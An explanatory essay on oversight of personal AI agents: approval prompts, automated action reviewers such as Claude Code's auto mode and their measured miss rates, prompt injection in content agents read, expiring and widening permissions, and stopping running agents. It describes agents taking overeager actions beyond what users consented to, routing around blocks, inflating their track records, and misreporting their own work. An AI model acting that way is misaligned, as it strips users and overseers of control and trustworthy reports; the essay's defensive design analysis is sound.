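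Bartak adds that a changed recipient must cancel an earlier approval. If the tester approves an email to the accounts department and the agent then finds a different address, it has to ask again. The same should apply to a changed amount, attachment or date. Software can enforce this by storing the approved details and comparing them with the action just before the agent takes it. Bartak proposes testing whether an out-of-date approval is rejected, but reports no results.

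The software should also copy the recipient and amount into the approval request directly from the action it is about to carry out. If the model writes the whole request, a mistaken or manipulated model can describe one action and perform another. The model can still supply the reason, since no other part of the system can provide it, but the software should label it as the agent's explanation. The user can then rely on the recipient and amount even if the explanation is wrong.

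Some approval requests are accurate but useless to the person who receives them. Anthropic gives the example of showing an office worker a one-line command that finds and deletes every temporary file in a folder. "Delete 212 temporary files from the Taxes folder; they will not go to the bin" is much easier to assess, especially if the user can open the list. If nobody can describe an action in terms the user understands, asking them achieves little, and the developer should block the action or limit its effects.

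An approval request should show the action, the recipient and the amount first, with the evidence one tap away. A person who has to scroll through three screens of evidence will probably approve without reading it.

### When nobody answers

An agent should never treat silence as approval. The user may be asleep, may have lost their phone or may not have seen the message. A notice like "I will send this at nine unless you object" is acceptable only as a courtesy, when the user has already given permission to send that kind of email.

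When the 2025 ChatGPT agent was logged in to something sensitive, such as email or a bank, it paused as soon as the user became inactive or left the conversation. This is safe, but it rules out the unattended work that people want from an always-on agent. Such an agent needs something useful to do while it waits for the user.

If the action will be just as useful tomorrow, the agent can work on other tasks while it waits for an answer. It should check the facts again before acting on a late answer, because the tester might have sent the invoice himself in the meantime. Each request also needs an expiry time, so that tapping an old notification doesn't trigger an action the user has forgotten.

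The agent can often do everything except the last step, as the dot did with the forgotten invoice. Stopping to ask then caused the tester little delay, because he only had to read the invoice and approve it. But a finished draft may seem more trustworthy than a question about what to write, so the agent should mark anything it has guessed.

Some actions have a reversible substitute. The agent can move a message to a folder instead of deleting it, or hold a seat instead of buying it if the airline offers free holds. The substitute must still fall within the user's permission and be reversible for everyone involved. A tentative calendar entry, for example, is easy to undo unless creating it sends invitations to colleagues.

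In other cases the agent should drop the task. If a sale ends at midnight and the user hasn't answered, the agent can mention the missed offer in the morning. It shouldn't keep sending reminders, which add to approval fatigue and may get a yes only because the user wants them to stop. The agent also shouldn't try another route to the same result while a request is unanswered. For example, if it hasn't received approval to email an invoice, it must not submit the invoice through the publication's website.

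None of this helps much with an action that is both urgent and irreversible, like booking the last seat during a storm. If the booking is within her permission, the agent can compare the expected loss from a wrong booking with the loss from missing the seat. It can't book a seat outside her permission, such as the $410 one, even if that comparison favours booking.

She could let the agent wake her for some decisions. Suppose being woken costs her $20 in annoyance and lost sleep. The agent thinks there is a 30% chance that she would reject the tight connection in Chicago, and a missed connection she never agreed to would cost her $400. If she is alert enough to choose correctly half the time, waking her prevents an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.5 × $400 = $60. That is more than $20, so the agent should wake her.

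It would be less trouble for her if the agent asked before she went to bed. At 11 pm, it knows that a storm is coming and can see that many of the alternative flights have short connections. She could say in a few seconds whether she would accept one, and the agent would have her answer when the airline cancels her flight at 2 am.

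## Can software approve actions while the user is away?

The traveller can settle one question about connections before bed, but her agent may take dozens of smaller actions overnight that nobody thought to ask about. An action reviewer can check each proposed action against her rules and her request, then allow it, block it or refer it to her.

Suppose she has also asked the agent to clear out her old travel emails. It proposes to move 60 hotel newsletters to the bin, and the reviewer allows this because it matches the request. If the agent then proposes to permanently delete the whole travel folder, including the tickets for a trip next month, the reviewer should block it. The agent then proposes to close her account with a hotel chain that sends a lot of newsletters. She might want this, or she might be saving up points, so the reviewer should leave the decision to her.

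A reviewer can apply fixed rules, use a language model to judge each action, or do both.

### Three designs

Sentinel checks everything Muse sends out. It runs on the same virtual machine as Muse, but Meta separates the two at the system level. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises whatever is leaving the machine. When it needs permission, it prompts the user, presumably in the Muse app or WhatsApp, where people talk to Muse. Sentinel may never check actions that stay inside the machine, such as Muse rewriting its own notes.

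OpenAI describes "a separate check before dots act" and Custom Rules in which users set their preferences. It has explained how a similar reviewer, Auto-review, works in its programming agent Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox and must request permission to act outside it. A second Codex agent grades each request, considering the user's intent, the surroundings, the security policy and the likely impact. OpenAI separates the two roles because the main agent is optimised to complete the user's task. The check in dots may work differently, but OpenAI also uses Auto-review for persistent agents that it runs itself. Some approvals always go to the user, including approvals for purchases through ChatGPT Wallet.

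Claude Code's auto mode reviews a programming agent's work, but Anthropic has published much more about how it performs. It is also spreading beyond programming. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on three of the company's plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains what happens to a proposed action:

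1. Ordinary rules let through actions that can't do much harm, such as reading files or editing files inside the project, where the user can review and undo changes.
2. A model checks everything else with a quick yes-or-no judgement. Anthropic instructs it to block if in doubt.
3. If the quick check flags the action, the same model looks again and reasons through the case before deciding.
4. If the model still blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without getting around the block.
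5. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running with no screen on which to ask, it ends the session.

A job that needs approval at night could be left mostly undone. xAI's agent, Grok Bot, has a milder version of this problem. If work that started without the user needs approval, the request expires after about ten minutes and the action doesn't run. xAI says the expired request may then include an option to allow that kind of action automatically in future. Accepting would save the user from finding the same job unfinished the next day, but they would be deciding on a standing permission when they are probably annoyed.

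### What the reviewer should read

Auto mode's reviewer reads little besides the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the reviewer to a bad decision, for instance through a claim that the user approved something earlier. It also removes the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, since these may contain hostile instructions. A separate check scans those contents before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like prompt injection.

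When Anthropic also gave the reviewer the agent's explanations and the content the agent had read, the reviewer became worse at catching overeager actions. When the reviewer had neither these nor the user's messages, it missed the fewest overeager actions of any setup, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

According to xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, Grok Bot's reviewer similarly counts only the user's own messages as requests, so a sentence in an email can't authorise anything.

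This design might have helped Summer Yue, whose agent apparently lost her instruction not to act. A reviewer that kept its own full copy of her messages would still have had the instruction and could have blocked the deletions.

However, the reviewer can't check where the agent got its facts. If a dot proposes an invoice for $600, the reviewer can't tell whether the figure came from an earlier invoice or the agent made it up. Anthropic accepts this for programming because the reviewer rarely needs the missing text. A personal agent's reviewer would need it more often. "Sure, that works for us" is harmless in reply to a dinner invitation, but in reply to a builder's quote it may commit the user to paying thousands of dollars. The reviewer can't tell these cases apart without some information about the message the agent is answering.

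Ordinary software could supply that information without showing the reviewer the whole message. For example, it could report that the sender isn't in the user's contacts and that the email has a quote attached. Anthropic has since done something similar for programmers. Before Claude sends code elsewhere, the reviewer is now told whether the destination is public or private.

When an agent gives work to a helper, the agent's instructions take the place of the user's message, so everything in them looks authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the helper starts, while the reviewer can still compare it with what the user wanted. It reviews the helper's actions again before the results go back to the agent.

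### How often is auto mode wrong?

Anthropic's May 2026 figure, that auto mode caught about 83% of overeager actions, is based on only 52 real actions. The company collected them from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Auto mode missed about nine of them, and with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Anthropic also ran auto mode on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, and auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

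In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. One user had asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer counted this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it applied one earlier approval to a similar action. Anthropic has tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but hasn't found a version that does more good than harm.

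An outside test produced much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios based on routine jobs such as restarting a service, with requests that varied in specificity. Auto mode, using the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed 115 of 142 unsafe actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 safe ones (20%). Judging from the totals, 51 of the missed actions never reached the reviewing model because the ordinary rules had already let them through. The model missed 70% of the unsafe actions it did check.

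The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, and another Claude model decided which actions were unsafe, with some human checking. The 81% figure is therefore a poor guide to everyday programming. But people often give personal agents vague requests, and a reviewer that fails mainly by misjudging what the user consented to will probably do worst on those.

Newer results are better, though they measure different things. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 89% of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with artificial cases before and after Anthropic strengthened it. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and auto mode also improved against attacks Anthropic had never had access to. Neither result shows how many overeager actions auto mode now misses in ordinary use, since Anthropic hasn't repeated the original test on a larger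 sample.

The effect of review on prompt injection is harder to assess because the agents themselves now resist most attacks. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average without auto mode, which leaves almost nothing for a reviewer to catch. The difference was larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and about 6% of the time with Auto-review on. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the 6% figure may be out of date.

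### An illustrative night

Suppose a personal agent takes 200 actions a night and 1% of them, or two, are overeager. A reviewer that misses 17% of overeager actions would let through 2 × 0.17 = 0.34 a night, or about one every three nights. The 200 actions and the 1% are invented for illustration, and the 17% comes from programming tasks.

The table also includes auto mode's quick check on its own, without the second look.

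| Reviewer | Overeager actions missed | Good actions wrongly blocked | Let through per night | Wrongly blocked per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| Quick check only | 6.6% | 8.5% | 0.13, or about one a week | 17 |
| Full auto mode | 17% | 0.4% | 0.34, or about one every three nights | 0.8 |

The second look makes auto mode much less annoying, but it also lets through more than twice as many overeager actions. That trade makes sense for a programmer who is waiting for results. An agent that works overnight could use the stricter setting for anything that can wait and give its user a list of the 17 blocked actions in the morning. The user would have to read the list every day, though, and might soon approve everything on it out of habit.

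The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the full version might let through anywhere from one overeager action every five nights to more than one every two nights.

### How many misses are too many?

The answer depends on how much harm an overeager action does when the reviewer misses it. In the example, the expected loss per night is 2 × m × L, where m is the share of overeager actions the reviewer misses and L is the harm from each missed action. The table shows the expected loss at a 17% miss rate and the miss rate that would keep it to $1 a night.

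| Overeager action | Harm | Expected loss per night | Miss rate needed for $1 a night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archives the wrong newsletter | $0.10 | $0.03 | Any, even with no reviewer |
| Makes a non-refundable booking | $500 | $170 | 0.1% |
| Transfers savings to the wrong account | $10,000 | $3,400 | 0.005% |

Few agents would make two overeager transfers a night, so losses would likely be lower than the last two rows show. But even if only one overeager action in 100 were a mistaken transfer, the expected loss would be $34 a night.

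A developer would also struggle to show that a reviewer was good enough for expensive actions. To be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 0.1% of dangerous actions, a tester would need to see it catch around 3,000 in a row. It is much easier to reduce L, as a single-use card does.

### Would a person do better?

Software can probably catch dangerous actions more reliably than a person who has already approved 50 requests. In Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one permission request had been swapped for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode caught 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

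Adding the testers' reviews to auto mode would have helped very little, because they blocked only six commands that auto mode allowed. They caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, which suggests that the missed commands were harder for people to catch too.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a person protecting their own savings might be more careful. But Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their mode, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

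Reviewers are also fast. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully. But while that person is asleep, the alternatives to a software reviewer are an agent that waits for approval and one that acts without any. A reviewer is clearly better than letting the agent act without approval. Whether it is better than waiting depends on how much the user loses if the work is delayed until morning.

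People may contribute more by reviewing plans than by reviewing individual actions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This may be because plans are wrong more often, but a plan is also easier to judge than a single command. The user of a personal agent could approve a plan in the evening and let software check each action against it overnight.

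A reviewer can also make the same mistakes as the agent. If the same company trained both models on similar data, both may read "sort out my subscriptions" as a request to cancel them. Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer stops the agent from persuading it, but both models can still make the same mistake independently. A reviewer from another developer might help, though the user would have to let a second company read the agent's proposed actions.

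A reviewer also cannot enforce a preference it has no information about, such as the traveller's unstated dislike of short connections. It might do better with her past bookings, if they showed that she always leaves two hours between flights.

### Rules for money, judgement for messages

A spending limit should be a fixed rule. Software can add up the payments and compare the total with a $400 limit without making a judgement, so a misleading email can't get a total of $410 approved. A developer can also test the rule on amounts just above and below the limit. A reviewing model would probably get this right nearly every time, but there is no reason to accept even a small chance of error when simple arithmetic is enough.

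Messages are different because their meaning depends on the situation. A rule that blocked the word "agree" would stop the agent from sending "I agree, the weather has been awful" but let it send "Go ahead with the roof". Requiring approval for every message would catch the one about the roof, but the user would also have to approve every remark about the weather. A model can usually tell the two kinds of message apart, and it can handle phrasings that nobody listed in advance.

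Some settings that look like fixed rules still rely on a model's judgement. Auto mode has "hard denies", which cover actions such as sending secrets outside the company. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve these, even if the user asks. But the reviewer first has to recognise that an action belongs to the category, so a hard deny is weaker than a network block. A plain-language preference such as "never spend more than $100 without asking" may have the same weakness. If a model interprets the sentence each time, it knows the user's limit but may not apply it correctly, so a limit on the card itself is safer.

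Meta has proposed a fixed rule for whole agents, called the Agents Rule of Two. Under this rule, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it reads material from untrusted sources, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. A personal agent with a mailbox has all three, so it needs a person's approval or some other reliable check before it acts. Overnight, the reviewer has to provide that check.

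A developer can combine fixed rules with a model's judgement and apply the strictest verdict, as AgentBound does with its own verdicts. If a traveller had written that she was thinking of cancelling her trip, the model could then hold back a $390 booking for it, even though the booking passes every rule.

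## How long should a permission last, and should a good record widen it?

An action reviewer compares each action with the user's permission, so it is little use if the permission is out of date. The traveller's permission to rebook her flight ended at 7 am, when she could decide for herself. An agent that sorts mail every night can't work like that, because nobody is awake at 2 am to grant access again. It needs a standing permission that outlasts any single session, and the user's circumstances may change a great deal while that permission lasts.

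### How a permission goes stale

Suppose a freelancer wants help with her tax return, so in March she lets her agent read her mailbox and upload documents to her accountant's website. After she files the return in April, the agent has no reason to upload anything. In June, her doctor starts emailing test results to the same mailbox. In August, the agent's developer replaces the model with one she has never used. The wording of the permission hasn't changed, but it now lets a model she didn't choose read her medical results and upload files.

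In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses the title phrase for access that outlasts the reason for it. A permission can also become outdated when the agent's activity changes. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, point out that moving from drafting to sending, or from browsing to buying, changes what the next action can do even if the model and its tools stay the same. The same can happen during a delay, as in Zhou and Zhang's example of a message that waits in a queue while its recipient's contact details change.

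Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Consent Outlives Context* that approvals kept from earlier tasks made later attacks on agents more likely to succeed. Limiting each approval to one task removes this danger, but the agent then has to ask again whenever a new task needs the same action, which defeats the purpose of a job that runs while its user sleeps.

### Four ways for a permission to end

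| The permission ends | For the tax return | A case where this fails |
|---|---|---|
| At a set time | On 30 April | The accountant asks for one more receipt on 2 May, and the agent can't send it |
| When the task is complete | When she files the return | "Keep my inbox tidy" is never complete |
| After a number of uses | After 20 uploads | She needs only 12, and the other eight are still available a year later |
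| When circumstances change | When the model, the mailbox or the accountant changes | The accountant's website starts sharing uploads with another company, and the agent's software can't detect this |

A deadline is the easiest of these to enforce, since software only has to check a clock, but automatic renewal can make it meaningless. According to Facebook's *Authentication Versus Data Access*, apps built with Facebook's software kits receive a login token that lasts about 60 days, but the kits refresh the token whenever the person uses the app. If an agent's token renewed every time the agent ran, a nightly job would keep the token valid indefinitely.

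A deadline also doesn't limit how much an agent can do before it passes. An agent stuck in a loop could upload thousands of files before a 30 April deadline, whereas a limit of 20 uploads would stop it after 20. Zhang and Zhang therefore give each permission a budget of actions, and note that a system can use a deadline as well.

It is hard to decide which changes of circumstance should end a permission. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes the strictest rule, which requires a new authorisation whenever a single byte of the agent changes. Under this rule, an agent that saves notes every night would lose its permission every night. A looser rule ends the permission only when the agent's list of tools changes, but it misses a new model, a new memory and a move from drafting messages to sending them.

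The freelancer could combine several rules, so that her permission ends when she files the return, after 20 uploads or on 31 May, whichever comes first. The later date leaves time for a stray receipt, and it still ends the permission if the software never detects that she has filed.

### Closing a permission when its job is done

Santos-Grueiro built PORTICO, a system that ends permissions by task. It works with coding agents, which often need a file for only one part of a job.

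1. Before the work starts, somebody writes a contract. It lists what the agent may use from the beginning, what it may request later, which events end each extra permission, and what is always forbidden.
2. When the agent needs something from the list of possible requests, it asks PORTICO, which checks the contract and issues a handle. This is a temporary code that works only for that file and that operation.
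3. The agent does the work using the handle.
4. An event that PORTICO trusts, such as a software test that PORTICO itself ran, closes the permission. The handle disappears from the options the model is given, and PORTICO rejects any later attempt to use it.

The agent's own statement that it has finished or needs more time does not affect the permission. Otherwise, a confused or manipulated agent could keep its access by never reporting that the job was done.

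Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reuse the old permission, PORTICO refused all ten times, while the other system always allowed it. This mostly confirms that PORTICO works as designed, since a system that never withdraws a permission is bound to accept it later.

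Closing permissions during a task can prevent an agent from completing it. On real software projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, while a system that kept permissions open for the whole task completed all 42. Some contracts closed a permission too early or provided no trusted way to reopen it, and some models did not request a new one.

A suitable closing event for the tax return would be the tax authority's own record that the return has arrived, not an email announcing it. If the accountant then wanted a correction in May, the agent would have to ask again. That is a nuisance, but the freelancer would know about it, whereas a permission left open gives no sign that anything is wrong. Many personal tasks have no clear ending. Santos-Grueiro also hasn't tested PORTICO with browsers or online services.

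### Growth under a fixed ceiling

A permission can also stay too narrow. An agent that has sorted mail well for six months may still ask before it moves a newsletter to the bin. Zhang and Zhang propose letting an agent's authority grow with experience, up to a ceiling that the user sets at the start and that experience cannot raise.

Let B be the ceiling, meaning everything the agent could ever do under this permission. At time t, the software proposes a set of powers based on the agent's record so far. The agent receives

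active powers = proposed powers ∩ B,

where ∩ keeps only what appears in both sets. Suppose the ceiling covers archiving messages, moving them to the bin and unsubscribing from newsletters. At first, only archiving is active. After a good record, the software activates the bin as well. If it also proposed letting the agent pay bills, the formula would remove that power, because paying bills is outside B. The user can allow it only by granting a new permission. Software may narrow the active powers at any time, but may widen them only on evidence that the permission specified in advance.

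The permission also includes a "transition envelope", a list of the kinds of change that don't suspend it. The list might include a new note about the user's favourite newsletters but not a new model. If the developer switches models, the software suspends the permission before the next action, even if that action is archiving one message. Archiving a message is well within the ceiling, but the user never judged the new model fit to do it.

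Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent can't exceed the ceiling, however it changes, as long as a checker outside its control sees every action and correctly works out the effects. They say a record of successes may be a reasonable basis for activating more powers, but the agent can influence that record, so the ceiling is the only guarantee against an attacker. Users should therefore choose a ceiling as if the agent already had every power under it.

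Choosing the ceiling is hard because a high one protects little and a low one brings back the interruptions. Zhang and Zhang offer no measurements, so nobody yet knows how often their scheme would suspend a permission that was still good.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose an agent has archived n newsletters without a mistake. If its true error rate were ε, the chance of such a record would be (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for ε gives about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound, the highest error rate consistent with the record at that confidence level.

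Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it has been in the medical literature since 1975, and drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that no patient in a trial had. For an agent, 300 clean actions support a bound of 1%, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean actions.

The approximation is poor for very short records, where the exact formula is better. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) uses the exact formula to criticise the common practice of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals. Taneja and Weber work at a company that makes software for controlling agents. Ten clean actions can't rule out an error rate of 25.9%, so the user can't yet tell a faultless agent from one that gets about a quarter of its actions wrong. The chance that the next action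 fails is a separate figure, which would be about 8% if every error rate had seemed equally likely beforehand.

The table shows how long a record must be before the expected loss per action is at most $1, using the earlier figures for the cost of a mistake. It assumes one booking and one transfer a month.

| Action | Loss from a mistake | Highest acceptable error rate | Clean actions needed | Time needed |
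|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archiving a newsletter | $0.10 | Any | None | None |
| Making a non-refundable booking | $500 | 0.2% | 1,500 | 125 years |
| Transferring savings | $10,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 2,500 years |

A good record can thus justify more freedom for frequent, low-stakes actions. An agent that archives 40 newsletters a day reaches 300 in about eight days. For rare, high-stakes actions, collecting enough evidence would take longer than the user's lifetime.

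Rare errors also add up. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a 0.5% error rate will make five mistakes on average in 1,000 unattended actions, and has a 99.3% chance of making at least one. Someone who can tolerate only one mistake a year should work out the acceptable error rate from the number of actions the agent takes in a year.

Their software restarts the count after every rejection. To support a bound of 5%, the agent needs 59 approvals in a row. If an agent is wrong exactly 5% of the time, the user would have to review about 392 actions on average before it got there. That is a lot of work for the user, and restarting the count also weakens the test. The 95% confidence applies to 59 actions chosen in advance. If the agent can keep trying, even a fairly bad one will eventually get 59 approvals in a row by luck. A developer could avoid this by judging the whole record, including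 the errors.

### Why the record may not carry over

The formula assumes that the actions are independent and similar to the ones the agent will take next. Three hundred newsletters from ten senders may be closer to ten trials than to 300, because an agent that recognises a sender once will probably do so every time. With ten trials, the bound would be about 25.9%.

Success with newsletters is even weaker evidence that an agent can handle payments. The agent can archive a newsletter once it recognises a mailing list, but before paying an invoice it has to check who sent it, whether the amount is right and whether the user has already paid. Criminals also have far more reason to forge invoices than newsletters. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A personal agent could gain an inflated reputation without choosing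 its tasks, since most of what its user gives it is easy.

Taneja and Weber note that if the user approved each action in the record, it shows how the agent performs under review, while she needs to know how it performs without review. They know of no way to work this out from the record alone. The record is even less reliable if the user is tired and misses errors. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its actions wrong and she catches only 5% of those errors. She would reject one action in 200, so the agent would have about a 22% chance of getting 300 approvals in a row, and about 30 of the approved actions would be wrong.

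When the model changes, an agent's past record no longer shows how reliable it is, because the record describes a different system. If the developer switches models every three months, an agent that makes one booking a month makes only three before the count should restart. Even if all three go well, they can't rule out an error rate of 63%. New memory has a similar effect, since the agent's notes influence what it does. Zhang and Zhang cite research in which even harmless experience made agents less safe in high-risk situations.

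But starting from nothing after every change would be excessive. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes reassessing an agent's authority after each relevant change and keeping the parts that existing evidence still covers. A new note about hotel preferences probably doesn't invalidate the agent's record on newsletters. A new model would need its own evidence, some of which the developer could gather by running the model on a copy of the user's past newsletters.

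The calculation also assumes that errors are accidental. Singh (2026) shows in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no finite clean record can rule out an adversary who waits until the system has earned trust. This is a reason to keep checking the system after that and to keep the trust revocable.

### If permissions never grow

Despite these problems, an argument for widening permissions is that users would otherwise find their own, worse ways to do it. OpenAI describes this happening with Codex, its programming agent. Strict approval rules frustrated people and often made long background sessions impossible. Some switched to full access, which removes the sandbox's protection. Others wrote rules that were much too broad, and OpenAI found a sizable minority of its internal users allowing every command that began in a certain way.

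Experienced users of Claude Code turn on full automatic approval more often than beginners do. Other users keep manual approval on but say yes to everything, which is hardly safer.

This is a strong argument for letting some permissions grow, but it doesn't apply equally to all of them. Most interruptions concern routine actions, so a user could avoid most of them by relaxing control only where a good record can justify it. Taneja and Weber had an agent follow 53 sets of published instructions, and their software stopped it 170 times, 145 of them for ordinary commands. Letting ordinary commands run unattended would have cut interruptions from 3.2 to 0.5 per set of instructions. The software would still have stopped the agent at every action it classed as too dangerous to allow on the basis of a good record.

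### Widening by type of action, or renewing by date

*The Agentic Company OS* (2026) assigns one of four trust levels to each of an agent's skills, instead of one level to the whole agent. At the lowest level, the agent only drafts. At the second, a person approves each draft before the agent acts. At the third, the agent acts by itself and a person checks a sample afterwards. At the fourth, it acts freely, subject to later audit. A sales agent might have the highest level for assessing potential customers and the lowest for negotiating contracts. The agent can't edit its own trust levels, and actions such as large refunds always need approval.

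The third level helps with the problem of records made under review, because the agent completes the sampled actions without prior approval. For a personal agent, software could pick 20 archived newsletters at random each week and ask the user whether each should have been archived. The software should make its selection after the agent has acted, so that the agent can't take extra care over those 20.

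Widening permissions by type of action also lets a user tighten one while loosening another. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a team whose agent updates third-party software packages for three months without incident, while two of its changes to the login system raise serious questions. The team gives the agent more freedom with the updates but still requires a person to approve login changes. Taneja and Weber likewise name 13 of their 33 types of action that a good record can never unlock, including deleting a code repository and using stored credentials.

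Periodic renewal is a way to check whether the user still wants the work done, which an agent's record can't show. The freelancer's agent could upload documents flawlessly for a year after she filed her return, improving its record with uploads she no longer wanted.

But renewal adds more requests. Someone who has to renew 20 connected apps every month gets 240 requests a year, and will soon renew them all without reading. The dates are also arbitrary. If the developer changes the model the day after a monthly renewal, the new model works for almost a month on a permission meant for the old one. Users could instead review permissions when they choose, which is less annoying but easy to forget. Techlicious reports that Muse's users can review and revoke its access at any time.

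For most personal agents, it would be better to widen permissions by type of action and ask for renewal when something relevant changes, or at least once a year. Permissions that the agent hasn't used for a few months could lapse automatically.

In the freelancer's case, the change of model in August would then produce a single message. It would tell her that the agent last uploaded a tax document in April and that this permission has ended. The agent would continue archiving newsletters, but would give her a larger sample to check until the new model had its own record. She would only have to decide whether the new model may go on reading a mailbox that now contains letters from her doctor.

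## How can a user stop an agent that is already acting?

The freelancer's upload permission ended when her agent had nothing left to send. Withdrawing a permission while the agent is using it is harder, because the agent may already have passed parts of the job to other agents, a mail provider or a shop.

Suppose a man's agent is organising his mother's 70th birthday party. At 8:50 one morning, the job has reached this point:

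- The agent has paid a shop $180 for decorations.
- An invitation to 40 guests is waiting at his mail provider, which will send it at 9:00.
- One helper agent is looking for a restaurant and has permission to book it.
- A second helper is about to add the party to the family calendar. His sister also uses this helper, and she gave it access to the calendar herself.

Then his sister phones to say that their mother will be abroad that weekend.

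### Four things "stop" can mean

A user who tries to stop an agent may want any of four things, and each can succeed while the others fail. The user may want to halt the model, so that it proposes no further actions; cancel only the current action, such as a restaurant booking; withdraw access, so that the user's accounts reject the agent's requests; or undo what the agent has already done.

| What he does | What succeeds | What still goes wrong |
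|---|---|---|
| Halts the model | The agent proposes nothing new | His mail provider sends the invitation at 9:00 |
| Cancels the restaurant booking | He doesn't owe the restaurant anything | The agent is still planning a party, so it tries another restaurant |
| Withdraws access to his mailbox | The agent can't send any more email | The invitation still goes out, and the restaurant helper carries on |
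| Returns the decorations | He gets his $180 back | The agent finds that the party has no decorations and orders more |

Cancelling one action is different from stopping the whole job, but people can easily confuse the two. xAI warns users of Grok Bot that an approval controls only the proposed action and "does not reverse work already completed", so someone who rejects the fifth step of a job still has to deal with the results of the first four.

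### Why a message in the chat is weak

When a user types "stop", the agent stops only if the model reads the message in time, interprets it correctly and complies. If each of these happened 95% of the time, independently of the others, the message would work about 86% of the time.

The model may read the user's stop message too late, as probably happened to Summer Yue. The message may also be ambiguous. "Stop, Mum's away that weekend" could mean the party is off or needs a new date, and an overeager agent might email all the guests to propose one. Even an agent that understands the message may finish something before stopping. The message won't reach the agent's helpers unless the agent passes it on.

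A control outside the model avoids these problems because it can end the agent's process regardless of what the model has understood. But a timer may start an always-on agent again an hour later, so the control has to turn off the timer too.

A user can disable the agent's credential, often from any device. The service then refuses the agent's requests, even if the agent is still running. This isn't always immediate, because some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, not whether anyone has cancelled it. On such a service, a ten-minute token could keep working for up to ten minutes after the user cancels it.

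A chat message has the advantage of letting the agent finish tidily. If software kills the process halfway through moving a folder, some files may be left in the old location and others in the new one. A sensible order is therefore to remove the agent's power to send, buy and delete, and then ask it what is unfinished. Its answer still needs checking, because agents sometimes misreport their own work.

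Agents also send stop requests to one another, and these have a similar weakness. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that cancellation is cooperative in both MCP, a standard for connecting agents to tools, and A2A, a standard for connecting agents to each other. An acknowledgement means only that the other side accepted the request or tried to cancel, so the work may still be running. The paper cites tests of agent frameworks in which subtasks kept running after a cancellation and tasks continued after they had supposedly timed out.

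The effect of a cancellation depends on how far the task has progressed. The receiving software can usually discard a task it hasn't accepted. An accepted task may be in a queue that survives a restart, and a running task may already have passed credentials to other agents.

### Ten minutes to stop a party

A user can block an agent's action before an outside service accepts it. After that, the user can recall the action only if the service allows it and hasn't yet carried the action out. Otherwise, the action is final, and the user can only try to make up for its effects.

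| Part of the job | Position at 8:50 | What he can do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's next action | He can block it | Pause the agent |
| The restaurant booking | He can block it until the restaurant accepts | Cancel the helper's permission as well as the agent's |
| The calendar entry | He can block it, or delete it later | Cancel the entry and leave his sister's access alone |
| The invitation | He can recall it until 9:00 | Cancel it in his mailbox |
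| The $180 payment | Final | Ask the shop for a refund |
| His address, which the shop now has | Final | Ask the shop to delete it |

The restaurant helper may run on a different server with its own token. If the software checks the original permission at every request, the helper's next request fails once the user has withdrawn that permission. Otherwise the helper can keep booking until its token expires or somebody cancels it.

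Disconnecting the agent from his mailbox doesn't stop the invitation, because the mail provider has already accepted the message and no longer needs the agent's token to send it. He has to cancel it himself before it goes out at 9:00. After that, he can only write to the 40 recipients to apologise.

Disabling his card prevents further charges but doesn't return the $180. A refund is a new transaction that the shop has to agree to, unless a scheme such as Link's purchase protection covers the order.

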